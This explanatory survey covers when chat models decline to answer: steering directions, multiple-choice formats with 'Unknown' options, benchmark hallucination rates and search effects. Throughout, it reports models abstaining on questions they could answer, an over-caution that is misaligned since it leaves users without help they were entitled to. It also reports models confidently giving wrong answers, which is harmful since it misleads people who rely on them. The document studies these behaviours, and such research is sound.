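Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to start from declining and to answer only if something overrides that. The models in the newer study seem to start towards an answer and to decline only after a late correction. "Start" probably means different things in these two descriptions. If it meant the same thing, they couldn't both be true of the same model on the same question.

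Nguyen and colleagues measured only what each part of the model adds directly to the logits. An early feature can activate "can't answer" features in later layers without adding anything to the logits itself. A default of declining could therefore exist from the beginning but appear in the margin only near the end, when later layers turn it into a preference for words like "I". The order in which contributions reach the output doesn't show which tendency is the default.

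The questions also differ. In Anthropic's examples, the model's response depends on whether it recognises a person's name. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 are about things that their paragraphs discuss, and KUQ's questions are about matters such as unsolved research problems, where every word may be familiar. If familiarity switches off the default of declining, many of these questions would switch it off too, and the model would answer when it shouldn't, as Haiku did about Karpathy. Anthropic's mechanism could then cause some of the failures that Nguyen's team counted.

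Different models probably also have different defaults. Three of the four models that Brzezinka compared never declined a question about an invented person, so they can't decline by default and answer only when they recognise the person. A model's default can also vary between datasets. For Llama 3.1 8B, the margin favoured abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions in MuSiQue but only 29% of those in KUQ, so the model seems to decline by default on MuSiQue.

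To settle this, someone would need to trace features and measure margins in one model on one set of questions, and neither team did so. In both accounts, though, a model can register a problem internally and answer anyway. Li and Gu also saw this in the written reasoning of Qwen3-4B.

### Is there one direction for declining?

Itai and colleagues used their matched pairs of questions, such as the one about *Casino Royale* with and without its year, to examine whether ambiguity and missing knowledge affect a model's activations in the same way. They worked mainly with Qwen3-4B.

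For each problem, they took 64 pairs and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average for the answerable questions, $\bar{x}^-$, from the average for the others, $\bar{x}^+$, and scaled the result to length 1:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\bar{x}^+ - \bar{x}^-}{\lVert \bar{x}^+ - \bar{x}^- \rVert}$$

They call this an *abstention direction*. When they took the two groups of questions from unrelated collections instead of using matched pairs, the resulting directions had weaker effects, probably because these directions also captured differences in topic and wording.

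Steering in the middle layers changed how often the model abstained. For example, the model was asked when "the bill" was introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance and originally answered 1940. With the ambiguity direction added, it noted in its reasoning that there were several bills and asked which one the user meant. But adding either direction also made the model abstain more often on clear, answerable questions, so steering did not necessarily make it better at choosing when to abstain.

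The researchers compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for ones at right angles. At the layers where steering worked best, the similarity between the ambiguity and missing-knowledge directions was 0.163, an angle of about 81 degrees. Random directions in this model typically have similarities within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap, though small, is real. It still affected behaviour, as subtracting the ambiguity direction also made the model abstain less on questions about invented things.

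Safety refusals are related to these kinds of abstention but distinct from them. Itai and colleagues found this, as did *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

The evidence on ambiguity and missing knowledge comes from two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, and the researchers tested the directions on pairs built the same way as the pairs that produced them. If the result holds more widely, it may explain why Luo and colleagues found that abstention training transfers so poorly. If each reason for declining relies mostly on its own direction, strengthening one direction would do little for the others.

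## What does a chat model do when it must choose from a fixed list?

A multiple-choice question gives a chat model a short list of possible answers, much like a classifier's. Researchers can test the same model with different lists, or change how a program reads its choice. If the model always answers in one setup and often declines in another, the setup must be responsible.

### Three ways to ask

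Suppose a chat model is asked when Marguerite Oldacre-Finch died and is given four options: A. 1871, B. 1884, C. 1891 and D. 1902. It gives the token "I" a probability of 0.90, as the start of "I have no record of this person". It gives "A" 0.01, "B" 0.02, "C" 0.06 and "D" 0.01.

One method, *option scoring*, compares only the probabilities of the four letters and picks the highest, as *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes. Here it picks C, which has a probability of 0.06/0.10, or 60%, once the four letters are rescaled to sum to one. Softmax would give the same result if the vocabulary contained only those four letters. This discards the 90% for "I" and turns the chat model into a classifier with four labels that always answers. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) uses a variant that puts each letter in turn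 after the question and picks the one that makes the whole text most probable.

The second method is to let the model write its reply. It will probably write that it has no record of her, even though that answer isn't on the list.

The third is to add an option such as "E. I don't know". Suppose the model now gives "E" a probability of 0.80 and "C" 0.10. Option scoring then picks E, so the model can decline even when a program reads only the letters. This option works like an extra label in a classifier, except that the designer adds it by typing it into the prompt.

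*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared option scoring with written replies in six older chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. On exam questions, the two methods gave different results 51.4% of the time for Llama 2 7B Chat and 9.0% of the time for Mixtral 8x7B. The Llama model's accuracy was 41.0% when it wrote its answers and 34.9% with option scoring. When writing its answers, it refused every question about moral scenarios, but option scoring still produced a letter for each. Those were safety refusals, but option scoring would hide an "I don't know" in the same way.

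Some of the mismatches came from the wording of the reply rather than from declining to answer. For example, a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" has "A" as its first token.

### Adding "Unknown" to the list

Ling, Liu and colleagues studied the third method in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. They asked three commercial models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) whether statements were true or false given some facts. Half of the problems came from FLD, a set of computer-generated logic puzzles, and half from *FOLIO* (2022), a set of short logical stories by Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues. In every problem, the facts were enough to determine the answer. The models reasoned step by step, then chose from either two options ("True" and "False") or three ("True", "False" and "Unknown").

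When "Unknown" was available, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points. The abstention rate was 15% to 22% on FOLIO and 39% to 69% on FLD. But adding "Unknown" to ordinary four-option questions about science, medicine and other subjects lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, and the abstention rate never exceeded 7.4%.

Ling and colleagues call this effect *Abstention Inflation* and argue that the models often could have answered. They went back to the problems on which a model had chosen "Unknown" and made it choose between "True" and "False". About 66% of these answers were correct. Guessing would get half of them right, so if the models knew a share $\alpha$ of the answers and guessed the rest,

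$$\alpha + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} = 0.66$$

which gives $\alpha = 0.32$. By this estimate, the models knew about a third of the answers they had withheld.

The true share may be lower. The follow-up message gave the model a second try and urged it to pay more attention. It also said that the problem could be reasoned out, which told the model that an answer existed. The drop in accuracy also suggests a lower share. If the models' other answers stayed the same, 19.8 of the 34.5 points of abstention replaced correct answers. That is 57%, which by the same formula means the models knew the answer in about 15% of those cases. GPT-5.4 nano on FLD, which abstained most, also did worst in the rerun. It got 52.5% right, which is statistically no better than guessing.

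Whether these abstentions are mistakes also depends on how heavily the grading penalizes wrong answers. Under ordinary grading, an answer with a 66% chance of being right is well worth giving. With a confidence target of 75%, a model that couldn't tell which of these answers were right should have withheld them all.

Offering "Unknown" as an option also changes the problem. If the only choices are "True" and "False", the facts must prove or disprove the statement, so a model that hasn't found a proof has reason to keep looking. In one FLD puzzle, the statement is "Kendra is presidential", which follows if a certain greenbottle "is a thirstiness". With two options, GPT-5.4 nano derived the fact about the greenbottle from four others and correctly answered "True". With "Unknown" as a third option, it noticed that this fact wasn't given directly, stopped and answered "Unknown". When Ling and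 colleagues asked models to explain their abstentions, the models nearly always said that the problem had no answer, not that it was too hard. That fits a model that stopped searching too early and took its failure to find a proof as evidence that none existed.

Replacing "Unknown" with a random word ("Triangular" or "Cerulean") changed abstention by an average of 2.5 points and never by more than 6.2. Ling and colleagues conclude that a third option triggers abstention whatever it means. But their instruction still asked whether the statement was "true, false, or undetermined". A person given that instruction and the options "True", "False" and "Triangular" would probably also take "Triangular" to mean "undetermined". The instruction for four-option questions contained no such word, which may partly explain why "Unknown" had so little effect there.

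The exact rates may not apply to the public versions of these models. The researchers tested the models through a partner company's service and report that they perform very differently there.

### Does tuning teach a surface pattern?

Ling and colleagues blame instruction tuning. In training examples, the correct response is to abstain both when a question has no answer and when it was too hard, so a model may learn only that choosing "Unknown" is often acceptable. They tested this by comparing base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 at four sizes. In the two smallest, E2B and E4B, tuning raised both accuracy and abstention. On FLD, each extra point of accuracy came with 0.8 to 1.5 extra points of abstention on answerable problems. In the 26B and 31B models, tuning still improved accuracy but hardly changed abstention. Abstention rose with size in the base models and fell with size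 in the tuned ones, so the larger base models chose "Unknown" fairly often even without instruction tuning.

They also examined the activations in three versions of Olmo 3 7B, which were the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning and one with reinforcement learning. They passed each layer's activations through the model's output layer, as if the network ended there, and calculated the ratio of the probability of "Unknown" to that of the two definite answers. Adding "Unknown" as an option raised the natural logarithm of this ratio at the last layer by 11.7 in the fine-tuned model, 5.4 in the base model (multiplying the ratio by about 220) and 0.6 in the one with reinforcement learning. Most of the change came in the last 8 of 33 layers.

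Ling and colleagues interpret this as a late override of answers the model had already computed. The evidence for this is weak. Any model that follows instructions should give more probability to a word listed as an option in the prompt. A late shift in the output can also have causes in earlier layers, as with the commit-abstain margin. The researchers didn't check whether the middle layers contained the right answer.

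The written reasoning doesn't settle the question either. A separate classifier labeled 40.6% of the reasoning behind the abstentions as pointing to the right answer and 37.4% as pointing to the opposite one. In one FOLIO problem, the facts imply that Jack is human. They also include the statement that Jack is "either a human or a phone", and Han and colleagues always use "either-or" to mean one and not both. Jack is therefore not a phone, and "Jack is a thing and an iPhone" is false. GPT-5.4 nano wrote that nothing forced Jack to be an iPhone and answered "Uncertain". The model never worked out that Jack must be human, so its reasoning supports "Uncertain", although Ling and colleagues present it as correct reasoning with the wrong final answer.

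In the same study, the models chose "Unknown" for 85.1% of the problems that the facts don't settle, compared with 34.5% of the answerable ones. This is the strongest evidence against a mere surface pattern, because a model that had only learned to pick the extra option would have picked it equally often for both. The models do respond to whether a problem has an answer, but they choose "Unknown" too often when it does.

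### Separating readiness from judgement

Signal detection theory gives a way to measure these two things separately. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies it to abstention. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which a model abstains when it should, and $F$ the share in which it abstains when it shouldn't. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

where $z$ converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that $z(50\%) = 0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. A higher $d'$ means that the model is better at telling the two kinds of case apart. A positive $c$ means that it leans towards answering, and a negative one that it leans towards abstaining. Moving a threshold changes $c$ but leaves $d'$ alone. For the average rates in the logic experiment, $d'$ is 1.44 and $c$ is −0.32.

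### What happens when the right answer is missing?

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* shows that an abstention rate means little without this comparison. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues made 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers about the Arctic. Every question had an option to abstain and came in two versions. In one, the other four options were the right answer and three wrong ones. In the other, a fourth wrong answer replaced the right one. Eight recent models answered each version three times. The last column of the table is calculated from their reported scores.

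| Model | Abstained, right answer on the list | Abstained, right answer missing | Share of answers correct, right answer on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% | 68% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% | 60% |
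| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 58% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% | 52% |

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5.05 points on average. After Wilcox and colleagues corrected for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Astra, Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are about equally poor at noticing when no option is right, with $d'$ values of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.26. They differ in $c$, which is −0.49 for Astra, 0.22 for Fable 5.1 and 1.39 for Gemini. Astra abstains more when the right answer is missing mainly because it abstains more in general, so comparing abstention rates on those questions alone would make it look much better than Gemini at noticing missing answers.

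Yet Astra's abstentions look sensible if wrong answers are penalized. When the right answer was on the list, Astra answered only 37% of the time but was right in 92% of those cases. Terra always answered and was right 52% of the time. If a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 1 and an abstention scored 0, Astra would earn about 31 points per 100 questions and Terra about 4. Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in this version as false because a valid option was available, but many of Astra's may just reflect uncertainty about which option was valid.

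This also helps explain why removing the answer had so little effect. If a model has no information about an Arctic finding, it has little basis for distinguishing four plausible options that include the right answer from four that don't. But missing knowledge can't explain the whole result, because Astra chose the right answer in about 34% of cases when it was available, and its abstention rate rose by only 11 percentage points when it wasn't. If its other replies stayed the same, Astra switched to a wrong option in about two-thirds of the cases it had got right.

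A model can get a multiple-choice question right by ruling out the worse options, without having an answer of its own. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, 2026) measured this by combining the options of several questions into one long list, so that each question had more plausible alternatives. On questions about long reading passages, accuracy fell from 71.2% to 47.4% for the open model gpt-oss-20b, but only from 95.5% to 92.3% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A model that relies on elimination will tend to pick the least bad option when the right one is not on the list.

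Models do much better when they can work out the answer and check it against the list. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the right answer from 1,118 maths questions with ten options each and told nine models to abstain if no option was valid. Their abstention rates ranged from 47.8% to 90.1%. Claude Sonnet 5 abstained on 79.3% of these questions, compared with 51.0% of the Arctic questions. GPT-5-mini abstained on 85.6% of the maths questions but only 53.5% of a smaller set from many subjects. Kim and Jung did not count false abstentions, though, so these high rates could partly reflect a readiness to abstain.

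Language models wrote and checked the Arctic questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

### How much does the wording matter?

Kim and Jung also varied the instructions, using questions that a model had always solved when the right answer was listed. With the right answer missing, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option for 9.1% of these questions when the prompt said that there might be no valid option, and for 31.2% when the prompt only stated the penalty for a wrong answer. Setting the penalty at 0.5, 1 or 2 points made almost no difference.

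That is a weak test of whether models respond to penalties, because a correct answer was worth 4 points. With a penalty of $k$, answering pays whenever

$$p > \frac{k}{4+k}$$

which is 11%, 20% or 33% for the three penalties. A model that suspected a mistake in its own working could reasonably guess under all of them. And a model that was certain no option was right should abstain under all of them.

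The effect of wording is not new. Madhusudhan, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?*, built a test called Abstain-QA, with 2,900 questions that all included the option "I Don't Know/None of the above". Half of the questions had no other right answer. One version of the prompt just showed the option, and another added a warning about the consequences of wrong answers. A third version put even more pressure on the model. Here are the results for two models on exam questions with the first two prompts. The false abstentions and $d'$ follow from the published rates:

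| Model and prompt | Abstained, right answer missing | Abstained, right answer on the list | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, no warning | 26.0% | 2.4% | 1.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, warning | 38.6% | 3.2% | 1.56 |
| Mistral 7B, no warning | 18.6% | 9.2% | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B, warning | 71.4% | 57.0% | 0.39 |

The warning made Mistral 7B abstain on nearly four times as many of the questions where it should have, which took it well past GPT-4 Turbo on that measure. But its $d'$ didn't improve, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 46.6% to 26.6%, so the warning only made it more cautious. GPT-4 Turbo gained more correct abstentions than false ones and lost just two points of accuracy. Both models are long out of date, but a change of prompt could still produce a similarly misleading gain in correct abstentions today.

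In one test, chat models also abstained more often when "none of these" was printed on the list than when only the instructions allowed it. Eltahir and colleagues removed two of the five right answers from each group of reading questions. In their pooled format, the instructions allowed "none" as an answer, but it wasn't on the list, and Qwen3-32B answered 99.3% of the questions that had no right answer. When each question had its own short list with "none of these" printed on it, it answered 52.2% of them, but its false abstentions rose from zero to 10.9%. With the option printed, all eleven models answered fewer of the questions that had no right answer, and ten made more false abstentions. The short lists also contained fewer tempting wrong answers, which may explain part of the difference.

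### Comparison with a trained "neutral" label

Some classifiers have long had an output that resembles "Unknown". An *entailment classifier*, such as the BART network that Li and colleagues tested, labels the second of two sentences "entailment" if it follows from the first, "contradiction" if it conflicts with it and "neutral" otherwise. Stanford NLP's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus* describes a common training set of 570,000 sentence pairs labelled by people, in which the three labels are about equally common.

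The classifier learns "neutral" from labelled examples, just as the shop's classifier learned "delivery". Suppose it gives a new pair probabilities of 0.70 for neutral, 0.20 for entailment and 0.10 for contradiction. If a designer removes the neutral output, entailment and contradiction become 0.67 and 0.33. Entailment is still twice as probable as contradiction, because the network's computation hasn't changed. A chat model's options are part of its input, so adding one can change the reasoning as well as the final choice, as happened in the puzzle about Kendra.

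Han and colleagues compared a classifier and a chat model on FOLIO, a set of statements to be labelled "True", "False" or "Unknown" based on given facts. For example, one story gives several facts about a turkey called Tom, and the right label for "Joey is a wild turkey" is "Unknown". They trained RoBERTa-large, a classifier with about 340 million parameters, on 1,001 labelled examples, and gave GPT-4 eight examples in its prompt. The classifier got 62.1% of the test statements right and GPT-4 got 64.2%. On statements whose correct label was "False" or "Unknown", the classifier got 61.9% right and GPT-4 got 54.0%. Both chose "True" too often. Today's models are very different from GPT-4, so we can't conclude much from this comparison about which approach is more accurate now. It shows that a classifier can learn to use an "Unknown" label about as well as a much larger chat model of the time.

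Chat models don't always lean towards the uncertain option, either. In *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks* (2024), GPT-4o judged statements based on FOLIO. It chose "Uncertain" for only 59% of the uncertain statements and 8% of the others. Its $d'$ of 1.62 was a little better than the average in the study by Ling and colleagues, but its $c$ of 0.58 shows the opposite leaning, away from "Uncertain". *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found a similar reluctance to choose "neutral" when chat models sorted Turkish texts into positive, negative and neutral. A trained classifier recognised 61% of the neutral texts, compared with 31% for Qwen3 32B and 16% for Llama 3.1 8B. The classifier had learned the boundaries of "neutral" from labelled examples, while the chat models had to rely on the word's ordinary meaning.

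Those boundaries depend on the quality of the labels. In *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another*, Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) argue that people interpret "neutral" inconsistently in entailment data and that the data often leaves out at least one important sense of the word. When *Lost in Inference* (2024) replaced the original labels in one dataset with the majority view of 100 people, the average accuracy of the models it tested rose by more than five points.

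Like "no answer" in SQuAD 2.0, "neutral" is a claim about the text, not an admission of ignorance. A classifier that can't determine which of the three labels is right has no label for that uncertainty. "Unknown" in a logic problem is likewise a claim about the given facts, but a chat model has also seen people use the word when they just didn't know. In the Kendra puzzle, GPT-5.4 nano's "Unknown" was false as a claim about the facts, though it would have been a fair description of the model's progress on the puzzle.

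## How often do current chat models decline, and is it on the right questions?

People who ask a chat model when Marguerite Oldacre-Finch died usually don't give it four possible years to choose from, so the model can write anything. AA-Omniscience, a test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, regularly measures how current models respond to such open-ended questions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software engineering.

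### How AA-Omniscience keeps score

Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis uses a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to compare each reply with a reference answer and grade it as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. If $C$ is the percentage of questions a model gets right and $W$ the percentage it gets wrong, then

$$\text{net score} = C - W, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{W}{100 - C}$$

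Abstentions and partial answers leave the net score unchanged, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. This corresponds to a confidence target of 0.5 in the scheme Kalai and colleagues proposed. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right.

Here are four made-up models, each with 100 questions:

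| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Net score | Hallucination rate | Share of its answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 47% |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 20% | 17% |
| C | 75 | 20 | 5 | 55 | 80% | 21% |
| D | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | – |

A and B would tie on an ordinary accuracy test, but nearly half of A's answers are wrong. C has the best net score, even though its hallucination rate is four times B's, because it answers more questions correctly. D responds "I don't know" to every question, so its hallucination rate is zero.

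The hallucination rate can improve when a model gets worse. If B declined ten of the questions it now gets right, it would have 40 right, 10 wrong and 50 declined. Its hallucination rate would fall from 20% to 17%, but its net score would also fall, from 40 to 30. So this rate is a poor guide to whether a model declines the right questions.

Two successive Google models differed in nearly the same way as A and B. Artificial Analysis measured accuracy of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, the newer model's hallucination rate was 38 percentage points lower. That is about 16 or 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, and about one fewer right answer.

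### The latest results

In the November 2026 results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy (79%) and the highest net score (67). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) calculates Carbon's 4.2% rate after excluding every question it got right. Voss also places Carbon among the models that got at least 45% of questions right. If so, Carbon answered at most 2.3% of all questions incorrectly.

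The three highest net scores all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, and the third is 64, so Carbon's net score can't be higher than 64. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is at most about 66%.

The table compares it with other leading models. The wrong and declined columns, all the ranges and limits, and Fable 5.2's hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
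|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | at most 65% | at most 22% | at least 13% | at most 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 45–66% | about 2% | 33–53% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 answers about nine questions in ten and gets 13% of those answers wrong. When it doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more than half the time. Carbon, by contrast, leaves at least a third of the questions without a full answer and is rarely wrong on the rest.

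Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on version 1.1, so Fable 5.2's lead over the older Claude models is probably real. Scores on the original version also rose quickly. At its launch in November 2025, only three models scored above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, reached 4.8. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-6 Astra at 44 on the same questions.

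The Claude Fable figures partly reflect answers from older Claude models. When a safety filter flags a request to Fable, Anthropic's service can pass it to an older model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened on 9% of the questions for Fable 5. Without the fallback, some of those replies might have been safety refusals, which would look like abstentions in the results.

### Do models that know more decline better?

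Current chat models don't reliably decline the right questions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor and found that the newer model had slightly more knowledge but also guessed more. Per 100 questions, it gave about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, which cancel out in the net score. A user for whom a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good would have been better off with the older model.

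The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro's hallucination rate fell sharply while its accuracy stayed about the same.

A developer's strengths can also change quickly. When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the strong results of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. By June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 held the record because of its accuracy. How much a model knows and how readily it declines seem to depend on separate training decisions.

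Some of the lowest hallucination rates belong to very small models. MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest in September, at 1%, and LFM3-1.7B now comes third at 8%. A model with one or two billion parameters can't store the answers to many specialist questions, so MiniCPM5-1B must decline nearly all of them. Declining that often is sensible for a model that knows so little, but it's much easier to learn than recognizing the few questions a model can't answer when it can answer most.

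The hallucination rate also becomes harder to lower as a model improves. Suppose 2% of the reference answers are wrong, and a model gives the true answers to those questions but the grader marks them incorrect. These grading errors add about 3 points to the hallucination rate of a model with 40% accuracy, but nearly 10 points for one with 79% accuracy. Artificial Analysis corrected some faulty questions for version 1.1, but a set of 3,000 probably still contains a few faulty ones.

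The hallucination rate affects the company's best-known ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. Fable 5.2 therefore gets about 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucinations, or 10.04 in total. If it correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of declining it, its accuracy would be 80%, with 12% wrong and 8% declined. Its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, and it would get 8.00 points plus 2.00, or 10.00 in total, slightly less than before.

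Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed reward guessing. This benchmark has a different flaw, which is that it can penalise a strong model for giving a high-confidence answer. The net score doesn't have this problem.

None of these figures shows how many of a model's abstentions were false. Every AA-Omniscience question has an answer, but we can't tell from a grade of "not attempted" whether the model would have got it right. We can test this by asking again and insisting on a best guess. When Kalai and colleagues did this with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, only about one in ten of the extra answers was right, so most of its abstentions had been justified. The same test on Carbon would show whether its abstentions are justified as often.

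### Asking the same questions every day

AA-Omniscience's specialist questions have stable answers. The public often asks about rules and figures that change, and Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* looks at how chatbots handle those. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff compared the replies with their own benchmark answers and scored them on five criteria:

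- factual accuracy
- transparency, which includes expressing uncertainty and admitting limits
- whether the information is current
- consistency over time and across different wordings
- civic responsibility, such as balance on political questions.

The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation about the more sensitive subjects. But they sometimes presented old information as current or missed a policy change. In a few cases they were clearly inconsistent, and one model stopped answering coherently.

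Daily repetition resembles the way Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence from repeated answers. A chatbot that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may be unsure, but each user sees only one fluent answer. (Its maker might also have updated it overnight, or a web search might have returned different pages.)

A model can answer consistently and still be out of date. If a benefit was worth the same amount for years and then changed, the model's training text may contain the old figure thousands of times. The model could give that figure every day with high confidence, because its internal signal of familiarity reflects how well it learned the outdated text. The more accurate models in AbstentionBench had a similar weakness.

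Full Fact also found that several models gave a single answer to questions on which the four nations of the UK have different rules. For example, the cost of an NHS prescription depends on whether the patient is in England, Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. A model asked about this should set out the differences or ask where the user lives, rather than say "I don't know", because it may well be able to give all four rules. Counting only outright refusals would miss cases where a model gives a single answer instead.

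### What happens when a model can look things up?

Many chat models can now search the web instead of guessing or declining. Searching should help with obscure facts. It can't help with a question that has no answer, and it may make the model less likely to identify the question as unanswerable.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without search. They used 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, and matched the two halves for topic and length. With search, a model could make up to ten searches of Wikipedia per question. The table shows the averages:

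| Problem with the question | Example | Abstained: without / with search | Similar answerable questions right: without / with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" | 65.0% / 60.4% | 40.7% / 60.2% |
| False premise | "How many eggs do tigers lay?" | 69.6% / 60.7% | 50.8% / 65.3% |
| Missing context | "What is the capital of Georgia?" | 27.7% / 22.0% | 73.8% / 80.6% |

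Overall, accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. (Xie and colleagues describe these as a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, which are relative changes.)

Much of the drop in abstention with search comes from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi K2 abstained slightly more often with search. Search therefore has a large benefit across models and only modestly reduces abstention in most of them.

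Whether search helps overall depends on the share of questions that are unanswerable. If mistakes on answerable and unanswerable questions count equally, the reported averages imply that search reduces mistakes unless more than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. If answering an unanswerable question is twice as bad as missing an answerable one, that threshold drops to about half. The share in ordinary use is surely lower than either threshold.

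Repeated searching is harder to justify. When Xie and colleagues let OpenAI's o4-mini make between 0 and 19 searches, its accuracy rose sharply with the first search and levelled off after about seven, but it kept getting worse at abstaining. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high had similar but tiny effects, with accuracy rising from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention falling from 46.6% to 45.4%. It also nearly tripled the computation needed for each correct reply.

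Models also abstained much more often when the search results included "negative evidence", meaning text that indicates the question has no answer. Such text will often not exist. A search for Marguerite Oldacre-Finch, an invented cartographer, would return pages about real cartographers and real people called Finch, with many years of death among them, but no page saying that she never existed. To decline, a model has to treat the lack of a matching page as evidence.

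All nine models are old by late 2026, and they used a fixed copy of Wikipedia in these tests, so newer models with better search tools may do better. An automatic judge graded the replies, and its grades matched people's 84% of the time.

A model without search should decline many questions because it lacks the facts to answer them. Search makes most of those questions answerable, so the ones a model should still decline are largely those with a problem in the question itself. Of these, the models in this study did worst on the kind that calls for a follow-up question, such as which Georgia the user means.

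### How much should a model hold back?

After a false abstention, users have to look elsewhere for an answer the model could have given, and they may give up or turn to a less careful source. How often a model should decline depends on how much worse a wrong answer would be than no answer.

Suppose a right answer gains a user 1 point and a wrong one loses them $k$ points. On AA-Omniscience questions, Fable 5.2 would score $79 - 12k$ points per 100 questions. Carbon would score about $66 - 1.4k$ at the top of its possible range and $45 - 2.3k$ at the bottom, so it would do better than Fable 5.2 once $k$ exceeds a value somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5. Fable 5.2 is probably the better choice for settling a casual argument, but a lawyer who would have to check every citation might prefer Carbon.

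Developers' published aims don't settle this balance. In the first version of its Model Spec, a 2024 document on how its models should behave, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That order supports penalising wrong answers, but it doesn't specify how likely an answer must be to be right before the model should give it. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and also treats being unhelpful as a real drawback.

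A hallucination rate of about 57% looks hard to reconcile with Anthropic's aim, but it might overstate the problem because AA-Omniscience doesn't grade hedged answers separately. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1891" is more honest than "1891", and a user can act on the warning. If many of Fable 5.2's wrong answers came with such warnings, the model would follow the constitution more closely than its score suggests. But the Model Spec still ranks a hedged wrong answer below no answer.

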